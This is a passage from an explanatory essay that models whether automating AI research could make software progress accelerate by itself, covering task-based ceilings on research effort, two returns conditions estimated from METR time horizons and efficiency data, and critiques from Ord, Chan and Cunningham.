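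A fuller test would be slow and expensive. A laboratory would have to let AI direct some of its research for months, give comparable staff and computing power to a human-led group, and compare the gains in algorithmic efficiency. The same delay makes it hard to train AI to choose research directions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has worked well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check each answer within minutes or hours. It may take months or years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then many other decisions have affected the outcome.

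## What happens when the human-only share keeps shrinking

AI agents take over research one small task at a time, such as tuning a training program or choosing the next step of an investigation. A fixed division between inventing and implementing therefore describes research at only one point in time. If the human-only share keeps shrinking, the limit on research effort keeps rising, and software progress might accelerate without more chips or staff.

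### A ceiling that rises

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated production as a large number of tasks, some of which machines can do, and applied the same idea to research. Tadepalli adapts their model to AI laboratories. People can do every research task, and AI can do a share α of them. (The AI Futures Model used α for something else.) The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. If a laboratory has L human researchers and AI labour grows without limit, research effort approaches:

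L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The human-only share is 1−α. Both of the earlier ceilings are special cases of the formula with L = 1. If AI does all the implementation, people must do a share s of the work, and the ceiling is s^(−1/(1−σ)). If AI does all the invention, people must do 1−s, and the ceiling is (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)). The ceiling depends on how much work only people can do, not on the kind of work.

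The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of L.

| Human-only share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

These figures assume that everyone moves to the remaining human tasks and does them well. This becomes less plausible as the share falls, because at 1% the whole staff would have to work on a hundredth of the original tasks. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, also covers the opposite extreme, in which people stop working when AI takes over their tasks. Under that assumption, the ceilings at σ = 0.5 would be only 2, 10 and 100.

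A higher ceiling does not raise research effort by itself. The next table shows research effort at σ = 0.5 for different amounts of AI labour. Effort and labour are both measured in human workforces.

| AI labour | Human-only share 50% | Human-only share 10% | Human-only share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 |
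| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI labour equals ten human workforces, reducing the human-only share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling 100-fold but leaves research effort at 11, because effort can never exceed total labour, human and AI together. When AI learns to do more tasks, the same AI labour is spread over more of them, so each gets less.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Aghion and colleagues showed that continuing automation can sustain growth even if the number of researchers never changes. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human-only work every year and σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises by 23% a year, because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. With λ = β = 1, algorithmic efficiency (A) can also grow by 23% a year indefinitely. If automation stops, A ends up at a higher level, but its growth falls back to the rate that growth in human staff can support.

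In their example, automation follows a fixed schedule and investment supplies the machines. Tadepalli instead holds the number of chips constant and makes both automation and AI labour depend on A, which now stands for the general level of AI technology. Each 1% rise in A reduces the human-only share by μ% and increases the AI labour that the chips can supply by η%.

Putting the ceiling into the equation for software progress gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β). If AI labour is the tighter limit, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λη − β). Growth can keep accelerating by itself only if both exponents are positive, which gives two conditions:

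capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

The capability condition requires the ceiling to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles, and the efficiency condition requires AI labour to do the same.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the laboratory has more and more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, but the tasks that still need people slow it down. The human-only share still shrinks, but too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, AI can do almost everything, but the chips cannot run enough copies of it. Progress then slows as the easy ideas run out, as it would in a laboratory with a nearly constant number of researchers.

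For example, let λ = β = 1 and σ = 0.5. When A = 1, the chips can supply as much AI labour as the human workforce, although AI can't yet do any of the tasks. The table shows the growth rate of A relative to its starting value.

| A | Efficiency returns 1.5, capability returns 0.5 | Efficiency returns 0.5, capability returns 2 | Efficiency returns 1.5, capability returns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
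| 10 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 31 |

Growth slows by about the same amount whichever condition fails, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory needs more people or more AI labour.

A laboratory can also get more AI labour by running agents on a larger share of its chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth can speed up research a lot, but it has to stop once the agents use most of the chips.

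### Estimating the two returns

Nobody can observe μ, η or β directly. Tadepalli shows that each return equals the ratio of two growth rates if technology and research effort have been growing steadily. The denominator is the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 log points a year.

The numerator of the efficiency returns is how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, not counting cheaper hardware. This rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where the computing power needed for a given score has been falling 3.2-fold a year. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. The average is 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold, a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

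The capability returns are harder to estimate, because no public list of research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, the human-only share is the share of working hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon.

Tadepalli estimates how that share changes from 96 tasks in METR's tests that skilled people have been timed completing. Among tasks of more than four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than a given length T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). This is a Pareto tail, like the one used earlier for the value of ideas, and it implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining human-only work.

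The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93 log points a year. About 46% of that growth comes from better software and the rest from more training compute, which the model holds constant. With σ = 0.61:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Doubling cumulative research effort would therefore raise the ceiling 11-fold but AI labour only 2.1-fold. Both conditions hold by these estimates, but a 7% fall in the efficiency returns would break the second.

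All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Wider or narrower ranges would change it, and the data are too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability. A more robust result is that the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The speed of efficiency progress also matters more than the other five inputs combined. Both conditions held in 85% of draws from the fastest fifth of its range and in none from the slowest fifth.

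### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The capability estimate depends on a few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli instead fits the tail to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent falls from 1.31 to 0.52 and the capability returns fall to 1.37. The returns are about 1.35 if the exponent stays at 1.31 and σ is 0. Either change alone leaves the condition satisfied, but both together reduce the returns to 0.53.

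In METR's set, tasks of more than four hours account for 74% of the working hours. Extending the tail with an exponent of 1.31 implies that tasks of more than 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, would account for only 0.6% of the hours. Long projects surely make up more of the research at an AI company than that. People can divide a long project into shorter tasks, but AI may not be able to decide how to divide it.

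A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. A researcher can compare two proposals in much less than a day, yet Claude Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance at such comparisons. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of this kind of judgement. If the last human-only tasks are short but hard to judge, a longer time horizon will not enable AI to do them. Therefore, 3.45 is probably too high for the invention that people still do, although it may be about right for implementation.

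### What constant elasticities leave out

The model assumes that the human-only share falls by the same percentage for every 1% rise in A, however small the share already is, so the share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If instead AI can never do the last 5% of research, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 stops rising at 400 times L, and growth in A eventually slows as it would under any fixed ceiling. Current data cannot rule this out, because 5% of the work is a small part of what anyone has measured.

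If AI becomes able to do all of the research, the capability condition no longer matters and only the efficiency condition remains. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider this case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, using estimates of the returns to research from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress.

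Efficiency returns only slightly above 1 would have a much smaller effect. The table shows how much AI labour per chip would have to grow before progress became ten times as fast, assuming λ = 1 and efficiency is the only limit.

| Efficiency returns | Growth in AI labour per chip needed for a tenfold acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.07 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.9 | 130 |

At returns of 1.07 and a starting rate of 0.92 log points a year, the tenfold acceleration would take about 15 years. It would also require software to make each chip a quadrillion times as productive, and software would almost certainly reach some physical limit before then. How far returns exceed 1 is therefore more important than whether they exceed it.

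Assuming a constant λ may also be too optimistic. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of people. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how the usual models project future acceleration from historical growth rates, but those rates come from much smaller workforces. If millions of AI researchers duplicated each other's work more than thousands of people do, λ would fall as AI labour grew, and both returns would fall with it.

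In Tadepalli's model, any self-sustaining acceleration also makes A infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this follows from the form of the equation. If dA/dt were proportional to A log A, for example, A would outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date.

Ord argues that a singularity requires the time between generations of AI to shrink towards zero. Suppose each generation doubles A and the first takes six months. If every generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. If none can take less than a month, A eventually doubles once a month, which is extremely fast but only exponential. If each generation improved A by a larger factor than the last, growth could be faster than exponential, but A would still be finite at every date. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months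 or more, though companies can improve a model after its main training run. Ord's argument weakens the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for a dangerously fast acceleration.

### Fixed chips

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments. Research could therefore be slow even with abundant AI labour and a tiny human-only share, if the laboratory lacked the chips to test its ideas.

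A rough correction is to count experiment compute as part of research effort. Counted this way, research inputs grew by 1.15 log points a year, according to Tadepalli. The capability returns then fall to 2.6 and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, so one of the two conditions no longer holds. This correction only changes the estimate of past inputs. If experiments strongly complement research labour, a fixed stock of chips could stop the acceleration even if both returns stayed above 1.

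If the number of chips is held constant, it also matters which past efficiency gains would have happened without larger training runs. One of the four estimates in Tadepalli's average counts only gains that do not depend on scale, which come to 0.09 log points a year. Counting all the gains in that study would raise that estimate to 0.80 and the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger models. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that help small models, so the low estimate may be too pessimistic.

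In practice, the supply of chips grows as better AI brings in revenue to pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this loop, along with the loops between different fields of research, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition. However, Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

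### Is progress already accelerating by itself?

Tadepalli's two conditions describe the long run. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough now. The figures mentioned earlier come from their work, which puts the threshold at about 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the recent value at about 9%.

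The threshold comes from three estimates. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (one log point), and the calculation assumes that a rise in A has the same effect. Doubling A therefore adds about 4.5 points. With λ/β equal to 1, research effort must double each time A doubles to keep A growing at the same rate. Each point must therefore increase research effort by roughly 15% for 4.5 points to double it.

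The 9% comes from spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, doubling A increases research effort by about 48%, but it would need to increase by 100%. Better AI still speeds up research, but too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The true figure may be lower than 9%, because the staff probably overestimated their uplift and research also needs compute. It may also be higher for recent models, since 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

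The threshold is just as uncertain. If λ/β is 2.1, the value implied by tenfold annual growth in A, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the present 9% would exceed it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that progress is not yet accelerating by itself. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains remain below the threshold but are probably approaching it. Their statement adds no independent support because it relies on the same calculation.

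Progress could fall short of this threshold today and still meet both of Tadepalli's conditions later. If AI can do most research tasks but AI labour is only as large as the human workforce, doubling AI labour raises research effort by 50%, because people supply half of the original total. The same doubling raises research effort by almost twice as much once AI labour is much larger than the human workforce, provided the human-only share is small enough.

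### When AI improves only part of the software

Even a strong acceleration may not last, as Cunningham and colleagues' example of two necessary processes shows. If each process has its own algorithm, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both start at 2, so A = 1, and AI can improve only the second.

| Improvement in the second algorithm | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain in A from a further 1% improvement |
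|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5% |
| Tenfold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0 |

A has the same values as research effort did at σ = 0.5 when AI multiplied only implementation, because adding costs is equivalent to using that production function with equal weights. This time the ceiling applies to the efficiency of the software. Unlimited research effort on the second algorithm cannot raise efficiency above it, even if no person is involved.

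Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". At first, a better second algorithm makes AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithm further. The loop then weakens because the second algorithm uses so little of the computing power that making it more efficient hardly matters. A company that measured only the algorithms AI was improving would see rapid progress long after overall efficiency had stalled.

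The first algorithm might be one whose improvements take months to test at full scale, such as the design of the network. Progress would speed up again if AI learned to improve that algorithm too, or if someone invented a training method that did not need it.
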